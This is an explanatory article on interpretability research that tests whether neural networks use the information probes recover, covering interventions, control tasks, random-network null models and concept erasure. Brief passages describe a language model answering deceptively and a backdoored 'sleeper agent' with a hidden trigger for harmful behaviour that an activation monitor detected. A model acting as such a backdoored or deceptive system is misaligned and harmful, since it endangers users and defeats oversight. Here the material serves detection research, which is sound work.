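# Testing Whether a Neural Network Uses the Representations Found Inside It

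## What a network contains and what it uses

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining the numbers inside them. Researchers in this field often show that some variable, such as the position of a piece on a game board or the truth of a statement, can be recovered from a network's internal state. The network may use that information to produce its output, but a network can also contain accurate information that has no effect on its answers. Telling these cases apart takes a different kind of experiment from the one that recovered the variable.

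### Choosing between "is" and "are"

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, however many words come between them. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the plural "teachers" is closer to the verb than "author" is. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, call an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor. A language model that picks "is" over "are" here cannot be matching the verb to the nearest noun.

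BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fills in a missing word from the words around it. The standard version turns each word of the sentence into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and passes the vectors through 12 layers. The vector at one layer and one word position is called an activation. Researchers read or change activations at a site, which is specified by a layer, a position, and sometimes a component within the layer. If x is the input, aₗ is the set of activations at layer l, and fₗ is the function that layer computes, then a₀ = x and aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), and the last layer's activations give the output. The output therefore depends on the input only through the activations, but it need not depend on everything in them.

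Most of a layer's arithmetic works on each position separately, but attention copies information from one position to another. Agreement relies on attention because the subject's number has to get from the noun to the position where the model predicts the verb. Before searching Pythia-70M, a six-layer model that predicts the next word, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, hypothesized how this could work for the prompt "The man I saw yesterday". In their hypothesis, the initial vector for "man" carries a mark for singular, and attention in some later layer copies that mark to the last position, "yesterday". The layer then converts the mark into a signal that favours singular verbs, and the final step, which scores every word in the vocabulary, gives "is" a higher score than "are". They found something close to this, except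 that the model mostly marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a variable from a trained network's activations. For grammatical number, a linear probe computes σ(θ·a + b), the probability that the noun is singular, where a is the vector of activations, θ is a learned vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the variable is recoverable at that site, or "decodable", as many papers put it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) reports that a linear probe removes nearly all uncertainty about a noun's number at every layer of BERT. At the position of the missing verb, a probe recovers none of this information before the first layer and almost all of it by the middle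 layers.

Probing does not involve the model's output. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that after the network supplies activations to the probe, neither the network nor its original task plays any further part in the experiment.

An intervention brings it back. The researcher runs a sentence through the model, changes the activation at some site partway through, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT. They found a few directions b₁, b₂ and so on that separate singular from plural subjects, and replaced the activation a with

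ã = a − α(λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …),

where λⱼ is the activation's coordinate along direction bⱼ and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1 the coordinates drop to zero, which should delete the number. At α = 2 they change sign, which should reverse it. Before the edit BERT conjugated 91.7% of verbs correctly; after an edit at layer 8, at all positions, it conjugated 84.6% incorrectly. Those figures come from α = 5 with eight directions, which pushes each coordinate to four times its original size on the opposite side, a good deal further than a real change of subject ought to. Milder settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects. This is evidence of causal use: the network's own computation depends on the represented variable when it produces the behaviour in question.

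### Why a variable can be present and unused

Early studies disagreed about how often a network uses the properties that probes recover from it. According to Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to edit a model's activations, saw agreement improve, and concluded that probes can find features the model uses. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed probed properties from a language model and found that a high probe score did not guarantee a large loss of performance.

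The simplest reason a network may contain a variable it does not use is that the variable is part of the input. "Teachers" is plural whether or not the task depends on number, and a vector that represents the word well enough for other purposes will usually encode its number too. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every subject was singular. Subject number was therefore constant and could not help with the task. Probes still recovered it with 76% to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data, probe accuracy was 77% to 82%.

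Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a separate comparison on ordinary data, Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, and probe accuracy for subject number fell to between 67% and 70%, still well above chance. The networks were either recurrent or simple sums of word vectors, so the percentages are a poor guide to a model like BERT, but the same thing could happen there. Because of that possibility, a probe result also needs its own controls before anyone attributes it to what the network learned.

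A variable can also correlate with the one that the network uses. Suppose that most plural subjects in a researcher's sentences are people and most singular ones are objects. A probe for number could then score well by detecting whether the noun names people. This concern is realistic because Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that responds to plural nouns for people in particular ("women", "children", many occupations), alongside others that respond mainly to objects or to words from art and religion.

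Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the parts of such a mixture. Their probe distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Then they deleted groups of features while the model answered "True" or "False". Deleting features that ranked high both in the probe and in estimated influence on the answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only in the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

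That contrast is less striking than it looks, because the researchers had chosen the effective features partly by their estimated influence on the same answer. When they chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The small overlap between the two rankings is a more robust result. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive. That is far more than chance would give, but the probe's weights alone would still have been a poor guide to which features drive the output. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models (2026)* reports a starker case in puzzle-solving networks. Linear probes recovered many variables of Sudoku, maze and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but deleting the directions they found had about as little effect as deleting random ones.

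Finally, a probe may detect a variable that the network has already used and no longer needs. Lasri and colleagues erased number from the noun's activation at one layer at a time. This impaired verb agreement up to layer 8 but not afterwards. At the position of the missing verb, erasure impaired agreement only after layer 9. The noun's number stays readable through the last layer because no later layer has to remove it, but by then the verb position encodes number separately. A probe on the noun would succeed at both layer 3 and layer 11, but the verb would depend on the probed information only at layer 3.

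The same experiments showed that BERT encodes grammatical number along different directions for nouns and for verbs. Erasing the verb directions at the noun did no damage, nor did erasing the noun directions at the verb. A test therefore needs to specify which representation of number it targets, because a researcher could remove the wrong one and conclude that BERT doesn't use number.

### What each kind of evidence supports

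Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this hierarchy to language models in *Position*, a paper arguing that interpretability claims generalise only with causal backing. Their example is refusal, in which a model declines to comply with a harmful request. In the table below, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

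| Level | Question about refusal | The evidence supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it. |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work against new jailbreaks. |
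| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change of activation would have produced a refusal? | On this run, that change would have produced one. | The same change works on other prompts. |

Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at the level above. The associational question is whether knowing the activation h improves a prediction of the output y, which we can test by comparing p(y | h) with p(y). The interventional question is whether y changes when the researcher sets the activation to h̃ instead of waiting for that value to occur, which we can test by comparing p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). The answers can differ because something upstream may influence both h and y. For example, an earlier layer might respond to some other property of the prompt, and that property might shift h and also, by a separate path, cause the model to refuse. A probe would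 then predict refusal very well from h, even though replacing h would not change whether the model refuses.

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it. For a probe on BERT, the estimand might be how well subject number can be predicted from the noun's activation at layer 8. For an intervention, it might be how much agreement accuracy changes, over a given set of sentences, when number is reversed at that site. Neither quantity determines the other, but the sentence "BERT encodes number at layer 8" could refer to either, so a paper can measure one and claim the other. Joshi and colleagues annotated a sample of 50 papers and found that about half of the claims could be read more strongly than the evidence allowed.

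Interventions also have limits, because an edit can change the output through a feature that does not affect it in that way in an unedited run. Solinsky and Pakhomov found such a feature in the fifth of Pythia-70M's six layers. Setting it high on the last word of a prompt pushed the model strongly and consistently towards plural verbs, and the feature had passed every earlier check. But in unedited runs on sentences like "The dog that the women see", its value followed the noun inside the relative clause ("women"), not the subject ("dog"), so the model was not using it for that kind of long-distance agreement. They concluded that a candidate feature must also take clearly separate values, in unedited runs, in contexts where it is supposed to matter and in those where it is not.

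The absence of an effect also does not show that a variable is unused. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is a second cue to the subject's number. When Hao and Linzen edited only the subject's position in such sentences, accuracy did not change. In sentences without a second cue, the same edit in the lower layers brought accuracy close to zero. The model relied on number in both cases, but the subject's activation was its only source of number in the second.

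The counterfactual level is harder to place. A doctor cannot observe the same patient with and without a drug, but a researcher can run the same prompt through a network with and without an edit and compare the results. For a fully specified edit, this gives the answer for that prompt. It does not by itself show which verb BERT would have chosen had "author" been plural, which is a counterfactual about the variable itself. Answering that requires grounds for thinking that the edit changes only number, and a statement of what is held fixed. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and they list as an open question when copying activations between runs amounts to a counterfactual at all. The term "counterfactual" is also used inconsistently. The abstract for the ICML conference presentation of *Position* describes counterfactuals as predictions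 of behaviour on unseen examples, which is a question about generalisation.

### Counting objects in a vision transformer

In the cases so far, information could be read from a network that did not use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, report both this mismatch and its reverse inside one small network. The network, ViT-B/32, is a 12-layer vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It also has one additional position, the CLS token, which gathers information for the final answer. The network had already been trained on ordinary photographs, and Huang and Chang trained it further to count from 1 to 10. Their images contained squares one patch in size and rectangles three patches long. They used 100 images for each count and held back a quarter of them for testing. The network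 reached 100% accuracy on both the training and the test images.

Linear probes were trained to predict the total count from three kinds of position: a patch with an object in it, a background patch, and the CLS token. All the probes did poorly in the early layers. In the middle layers, accuracy from the CLS token rose sharply to above 90%, while accuracy from object patches climbed slowly and passed 90% only in the final layers.

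To test whether the network used the representations it contained, researchers copied activations from a run on one image into the same layer of a run on another, a technique called activation patching. One image held two objects, A and B, and the other was identical but lacked B. They copied the activations at B's position, A's position or the CLS token in each direction between the two images, six experiments in all, and measured the difference between the network's scores for "2" and "1".

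Transplanting B into the image without it changed the answer from 1 to 2, and covering B with a blank patch changed it from 2 to 1, but only in early layers. More surprisingly, swapping object A's activations between runs changed the answer in the middle layers, even though A is present in both images. A's activation from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and its activation from the one-object run changed it from 2 to 1. In the final layers, probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting their activations had no effect on the answer. The count was also readable from the CLS token from the middle layers onward, but transplanting that token's activation changed the answer only in the final layers.

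The architecture partly explains this for the last layer. A standard vision transformer takes its answer from the CLS token, so after the last round of attention, object patches can't affect the output, even if a probe can still find information in them. But the effect faded somewhat earlier. In an image pair with counts of 4 and 1, transplanting the one object that both images shared raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from zero) but left it at 1 at layers 9 to 11.

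The finding that weakly readable patches change the answer is compatible with Lasri and colleagues' argument that a network can use a property only if the property is extractable from its activations. A linear probe measures one restricted form of extraction, and this one had only about 750 training images. The probe also had to classify the total as one of ten possibilities, whereas the transplant only had to change the answer from one count to another. A patch could do that with a rough signal that there is more elsewhere in the image. Results from the larger images are consistent with this, since in the pair with counts of 4 and 1, adding squares to the transplant never restored the full count of 4.

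Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers attention is still reading from the object patches and writing to the CLS token, so later layers overwrite anything transplanted into that token. They call this account preliminary, and their evidence covers only 20 image pairs and one trained network. It is still enough to show the risk in a common shortcut, running probes at every layer and intervening only where they score best. In this network, that would have meant intervening on the object patches at the layers where they no longer mattered.

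### The order of a study

A study of causal use begins with recovering the variable, because a researcher needs some account of where and how it is stored before editing it. A weak probe result is a reason to look harder at a site. The researcher then deletes the variable and checks whether the behaviour suffers. Swapping the variable's value for another is a stricter test. Hao and Linzen read a fall in agreement accuracy to about 50% as a sign that number is gone, and only a fall towards 0% as a sign that the opposite number has taken its place. Many kinds of damage could cause a fall to 50%, but a fall towards 0% requires the model to give one particular wrong answer, which the researcher can specify in advance. Interchange interventions build on this idea, taking the replacement value from a run on a second input.

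Next, the researcher runs matched controls, making edits of the same size and kind that carry no information about the variable, to find out how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all. The researcher then checks whether the original edit acts through the computation that the network performs on ordinary inputs, a check that the Pythia-70M feature failed. Replication tests whether the result holds when the network is trained from a new random start. Hao and Linzen obtained similar results on 25 separately trained copies of BERT. The researcher words the claim last, because it has to name the site, behaviour, inputs and edit that the earlier steps covered.

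## Checking that a recovered structure was learned by the network

To train a probe for grammatical number, a researcher collects sentences, labels each subject as singular or plural, and runs the sentences through the network with its weights frozen. The researcher saves the activation vector at one site for each sentence and pairs it with the sentence's label. The researcher then fits the probe on some of these pairs, uses others to choose settings such as the probe's size, and measures accuracy on the rest.

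A probe's score should be judged against what guessing would achieve. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained a probe on the activations of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The probe was right 87% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have been right 78% of the time.

Even a score far above that baseline can mislead in three ways. The probe may have memorized the labels, using the activations only to tell words apart. The labels may be easy to predict from the input, so that a probe trained on an untrained network's activations would score just as well. Or the probe may be detecting another variable that correlates with the labelled one.

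### A task that only memory can solve

"Teachers" is plural wherever it appears. A probe that can identify the word from its activation can therefore learn a list of plural words from the training data, and it will score well whether or not the network represents grammatical number. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how well a probe can score by memorizing words like this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun" or "past-tense verb". They probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that processes text with recurrent layers.

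For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, roughly in proportion to how often the tags occur in real text, and gave every occurrence of the word that same tag. "Teachers" might become a preposition throughout. Since no rule of English connects words to their random tags, a probe can do well only by identifying each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

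selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, each with 1,000 units by default. In the restricted versions, every probe had to compress the activation into 10 numbers. Some differences in the table are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
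|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, restricted | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All six probes score almost the same on real tags, so accuracy alone is no reason to prefer one. The control task shows that the default multilayer probes could have reached most of their accuracy by memorising, though not that they did. Restricting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and memorising ability by about 12 points. Dropout, a common way to limit a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help. With two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

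There is no fixed selectivity that a probe must reach. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on this task and 93.0% on its control, for a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a higher selectivity, 6.6, but scored only 89.0% on the real task. They concluded that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably choose the probe with a hidden layer to extract it.

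### What control tasks measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that a control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity then means choosing probes that memorise badly, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising.

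They also questioned whether anyone should restrict a probe at all. On their account, probing estimates the mutual information between a property T and an activation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the closest estimate. But the argument leads somewhere awkward for probing in general. If BERT never assigns two different sentences the same activations, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, and the activations must hold exactly as much information about T as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about English and nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a network lets a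 property be extracted, and they left the definition of "easily" to future work.

They proposed replacing control tasks with control functions. A control function c removes some information from the activation R, and the researcher measures how much more R reveals about the property T than c(R) does, I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)). In their experiments, c replaced BERT's vector for a word, which depends on the sentence, with a vector that depends only on the word. English part-of-speech tags had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits and fastText's context-free vectors left 0.39, so context contributed only 0.16 bits. BERT beat fastText in just five of the eleven languages they tried. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found control tasks and control functions almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments, so the choice between them matters little.

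Li and colleagues found a more damaging problem for control tasks. If random tags test only the probe, the same probe should score about the same on them whichever network supplies the activations. They tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. A multilayer probe scored 69.6% on random tags with the trained network and 45.7% with the random one, while a linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the activations, which changes when the network is trained.

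This dependence can reverse a conclusion. Li and colleagues tested their own method, which trains a short prefix to the input and has GPT-2 itself produce the label. It had the lowest selectivity of their three probes, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the multilayer probe and 40.8 for the linear one. But on the random network it scored 13.1% on real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe scored 47.9%. By that measure, the prefix learned the least on its own. It is therefore sensible to report each probe's accuracy on both the real and control tasks, for both the trained network and a random one.

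Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used another measure, which penalises the probe for its complexity. Suppose two people both have the activations, and one must send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can describe a probe and then correct its mistakes. The message is shorter when a simple rule predicts the labels well from the activations than when the probe has to memorise random tags. On Hewitt and Liang's data, this measure distinguished real tags from random ones even with a probe that had scored poorly on selectivity, and without any tuning of the probe's size. Message length is also one way to define "easily extracted" precisely, although it still depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data.

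### New words and new sentence types

Memorising fails on words that the probe has never met. Pimentel and colleagues worked out how well a pure lookup table would do on a control task, if it guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words:

accuracy = 1 − (share of unfamiliar words) × (error rate of the guess).

Consider a lookup table that memorises the answer for each training word and guesses when a word is unfamiliar. If 4% of test words are unfamiliar and 15% of its guesses are right, the table scores 96.6%. If every test word is unfamiliar, it scores 15%. A researcher can therefore remove the benefit of memorising by splitting the vocabulary before collecting activations, so that no noun appears in both the training and the test sentences. Splitting by sentence, the usual practice, leaves most words in both sets.

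A probe can rely on spelling even when it is tested on held-out words. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their multilayer probe often mislabelled proper names ending in "-s" as plural, such as "Systems" in the name of a company. A test set for grammatical number should therefore include plurals like "women" and "children", and singulars like "bus".

A probe can also score well by exploiting a pattern in the sentence templates. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at the verb to predict the subject's number, using only sentences like "The author that the teachers admire", where the other noun always has the opposite number. The probe could reverse the number of "teachers" and score perfectly without any information about "author". It would then get every answer wrong on a template where both nouns are singular. If a probe performs well on several kinds of template, including some that break this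 correlation, that is much stronger evidence that it is reading the subject's number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, lists 2021 work by Hall Maudslay and Cotterell among its examples of syntax probes failing to generalise.

A researcher who knows what the correlated variable is can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will lead to success. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. The researchers built two controls. One gives every activation from the same position the same random label, so that only position can predict it. The other shuffles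 the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks every other link.

The second control gives the cleaner comparison because a probe trained on the shuffled labels can use position too. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The real probes beat the shuffled ones in all 50 cases at the layers the paper focuses on, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation, but other variables that the researchers didn't control for could still explain the difference.

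### Networks that have learned nothing

A null model is a system or dataset that lacks the claimed structure. Researchers analyse it by the same method for comparison. For probing, the most common null model is a copy of the network with random weights. Random layers scramble a word's vector, but they seldom give two different words the same vector, so a probe can still learn which words are plural.

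Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe on the result reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tags. A probe on ELMo's second trained layer reached 96.6%, so accuracy alone suggests that training added very little. But selectivity, measured with the control task, was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that a probe on the trained layer relies less on recognising words. The objection from Li and colleagues doesn't apply to this use of control tasks, because the probe is held constant and any difference in control accuracy comes from the representations.

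The amount of training data for the probe also matters. Hewitt and Liang describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which an untrained network nearly matched trained ones on part-of-speech tagging. When the probe was given fewer training examples, the trained networks did clearly better, presumably because a probe needs more examples to memorise a vocabulary than to learn a general rule.

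The choice of which weights to randomise also matters. Li and colleagues' multilayer probe scored 94.0% on trained GPT-2 and 47.9% on the random copy, a far larger gap than in ELMo. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2, including its word vectors, whereas Hewitt and Liang's untrained network still received word vectors that ELMo had learned.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy instead removed the structure from the training data. They could recover subject number from their networks about as well when every training subject was singular, which shows that a network can learn a property in training that its task doesn't require. Later studies, which Belinkov summarises, give mixed results on whether being able to recover a property is even weak evidence that the network uses it. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that when a property was easier to extract, by Voita and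 Titov's measure, a model's predictions were more often consistent with it. Tamkin and colleagues (2020) found a mismatch between the representations with high probe scores and those that mattered when they trained the network further on the same task. The control used by Ravichander and colleagues is hard to apply to a large language model because it requires retraining the model on a dataset in which the property never varies.

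Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, even though they learn without labels. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the inputs that activate it and try to find what they have in common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised transformers and still got features that appeared interpretable. If random layers preserve the identity of words, a feature can respond to one word or a family of similar inputs, and a person reading its top examples will see a real pattern that comes from the text. Anyone who presents such features as evidence of what a model has learned therefore needs to compare them with features from a dictionary trained on a random copy of the model. Later work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and others found that features from trained networks often fail to generalise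 to new settings, which a comparison with random weights would not reveal.

### Testing a score against random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with the standard software of the time. The results appeared to show that parts of the fish's brain responded to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested each of a great many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some results were significant by chance.

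*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recreates this with BERT. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some did, at p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect a standard correction to remove these findings. Testing ten components in each of 12 layers, for example, would produce about six significant results in 120 tests by chance.

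A simple probe on the same random network also did better than guessing, and no correction for multiple tests would remove that result. Even a random network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, so some trace of them probably remains in the average, and the probe can learn to tell them apart. The claim "sentiment is recoverable from this network" is true here, but it wrongly suggests that the network learned something about sentiment.

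To test that suggestion, the paper proposes comparing the trained network's score with those of many null models. The researcher creates B random networks, repeats the whole analysis on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the trained network among the candidates. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of B + 1 similar networks, and its chance of scoring highest would be 1/(B + 1). With B = 20, the smallest possible p is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048. If a probe scores 83% on the trained network and no more than 79% on any of 20 random ones, the result is just significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network had scored 84%, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result would not be significant. With B = 100, the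 smallest possible p is about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if four random networks match or beat the trained one.

Twenty random networks are enough for a single test, but not for testing many layers separately. If 12 layers are tested with a Bonferroni correction, each layer's p-value must be at most 0.05/12, which is possible only with at least 239 random networks. Twenty is enough if we take the best layer's score from each network, trained or random, and run one test on those scores.

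The researchers applied the test to three probing results, with 100 null models each. For sentiment, a linear probe on ordinary BERT did far better than chance at every layer, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks at any layer. If they used the 0.05 threshold, at least five of the 100 random networks matched the trained one at each layer. Beating chance on this dataset was therefore no evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the probe had only 1,000 sentences and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. For part-of-speech tags, with 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

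The third test revisited Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that language models contain a map of the world, because a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. The researchers randomised the layers of the language model Pythia-160M but kept its learned word vectors. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, which fell to about 38% after the vectors had passed through all the random layers. The later layers of the real model did significantly better, so they contribute something, but most of the recoverable geography is present before the first layer. The network therefore keeps much of its geographical information in the word vectors, and because those vectors come from training, the result does not show that the network learned little geography.

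### Choosing the null model

That example shows how much the conclusion depends on what the null model leaves intact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to randomising everything and recommends that researchers report which they chose. Each alternative preserves some features of the original experiment and destroys others, and this determines what question researchers can test with it.

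| Null model | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Could this score arise without any training? |
| Layers random, word vectors kept | Architecture, input and learned word vectors | Do the trained layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| Labels shuffled | The activations and how common each label is | Could the probe reach this score by fitting noise? |
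| Activations randomly rotated | All distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on individual neurons? |
| Partly trained network | Whatever the network had learned by then | Did the structure appear before or after this point in training? |

Shuffling labels takes the least computation of these, since the researcher can reuse the saved activations, but its results are easy to over-interpret. The probe on random BERT would probably pass a test against shuffled labels, because the words themselves predict sentiment. Passing shows that the activations and labels are related, but not that the network learned the relation. Researchers also use shuffled labels for a different purpose, to build controls for interventions.

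Randomly rotating the activations can test claims about individual neurons, but not claims about what a linear probe can decode. If Q is a random rotation, then θ·a = (Qθ)·(Qa), so for any linear probe on the original activations there is one on the rotated activations that gives identical answers. The null scores will match the observed one apart from small differences in fitting, so the test will show no difference however much the network has learned. Rotation can test a claim that one particular neuron represents plural nouns, because it spreads that neuron's value over many coordinates. If single coordinates of the rotated activations track plurality equally well, there is nothing special about the neuron.

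The paper mentions partly trained networks but doesn't test any. Successive checkpoints, the copies of a network that its developers save during training, are stages of one process, so they can't serve as the B independent draws in the formula for p. They can still help show when a network learns a structure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that language models tend to learn features for individual words and surface statistics before more abstract ones. An early checkpoint can therefore show how well a probe does with word statistics alone. But a model may learn grammatical number so early that even the first saved checkpoint already contains it. The researcher should also fit a new probe at each checkpoint, because the directions that represent a feature drift during training, and an old probe could fail on a network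 that still has the information.

### What a probe can establish

Suppose a small probe for subject number in BERT does well on new nouns and new sentence types, does much worse on random tags, and does better than probes trained on 100 random networks. The researcher can then say that training BERT made the subject's number recoverable at that site by a simple probe.

A recovered direction can be useful for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't use it in its own computation. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and others on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in its input sets off harmful behaviour. The researchers took the average difference in activation between answering "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Scoring new inputs along that direction identified the triggered ones with an AUROC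 above 99%. The researchers thought this worked because triggered and ordinary inputs lie so far apart that many directions would separate them.

None of these controls tests whether the network uses the recovered structure. A probe for grammatical number on the noun in BERT's last layers could pass them all, even though Lasri and colleagues found that BERT's choice of verb form no longer depended on the number stored there.

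## Removing the information and measuring what changes

If BERT uses a subject's grammatical number to choose a verb form, erasing that information from its activations should make it produce more agreement errors. This is a necessity test, in which a researcher erases a variable at one site and compares the network's behaviour with and without the edit. A drop in performance suggests that the behaviour depended on the variable, and no drop suggests that it didn't. Either inference can be wrong, because the edit may also remove other information or leave some of the variable behind.

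Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, built a procedure around this idea:

1. Train a probe and confirm that it recovers the variable.
2. Erase the variable and confirm that a newly trained probe does no better than guessing.
3. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations and measure its performance.
4. Delete the same number of random directions instead, and compare the damage.
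5. Give the network the variable back, and check whether performance returns.

### Three ways to erase a variable

As in Hao and Linzen's edit at α = 1, the researcher can make a linear probe useless by setting the activation's coordinate along the probe's direction w to zero:

Pa = a − w(w·a)/(w·w).

Deleting the direction w = (1, 0), for example, changes the activation (3, 2) to (0, 2). One deletion is seldom enough, since training a new probe can often reveal another direction that predicts the variable. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, deletes its directions, and repeats this on what remains until new probes predict the variable little better than chance. A probe for 41 labels has 41 directions, so the number of deleted directions grows quickly.

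Mean projection removes information about a variable without using a probe. For a variable with two values, the researcher subtracts one group's average activation from the other's and deletes the direction of the difference. With more groups, the researcher deletes one direction for each group, the difference between its average and the average of all the others. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared a single mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less.

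LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. They proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activation. The proof in one direction is short. For the usual convex losses, a linear probe's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average activation. If all the averages coincide, the probe might as well give every input the same answer. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

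r(a) = a − W⁺QW(a − μ).

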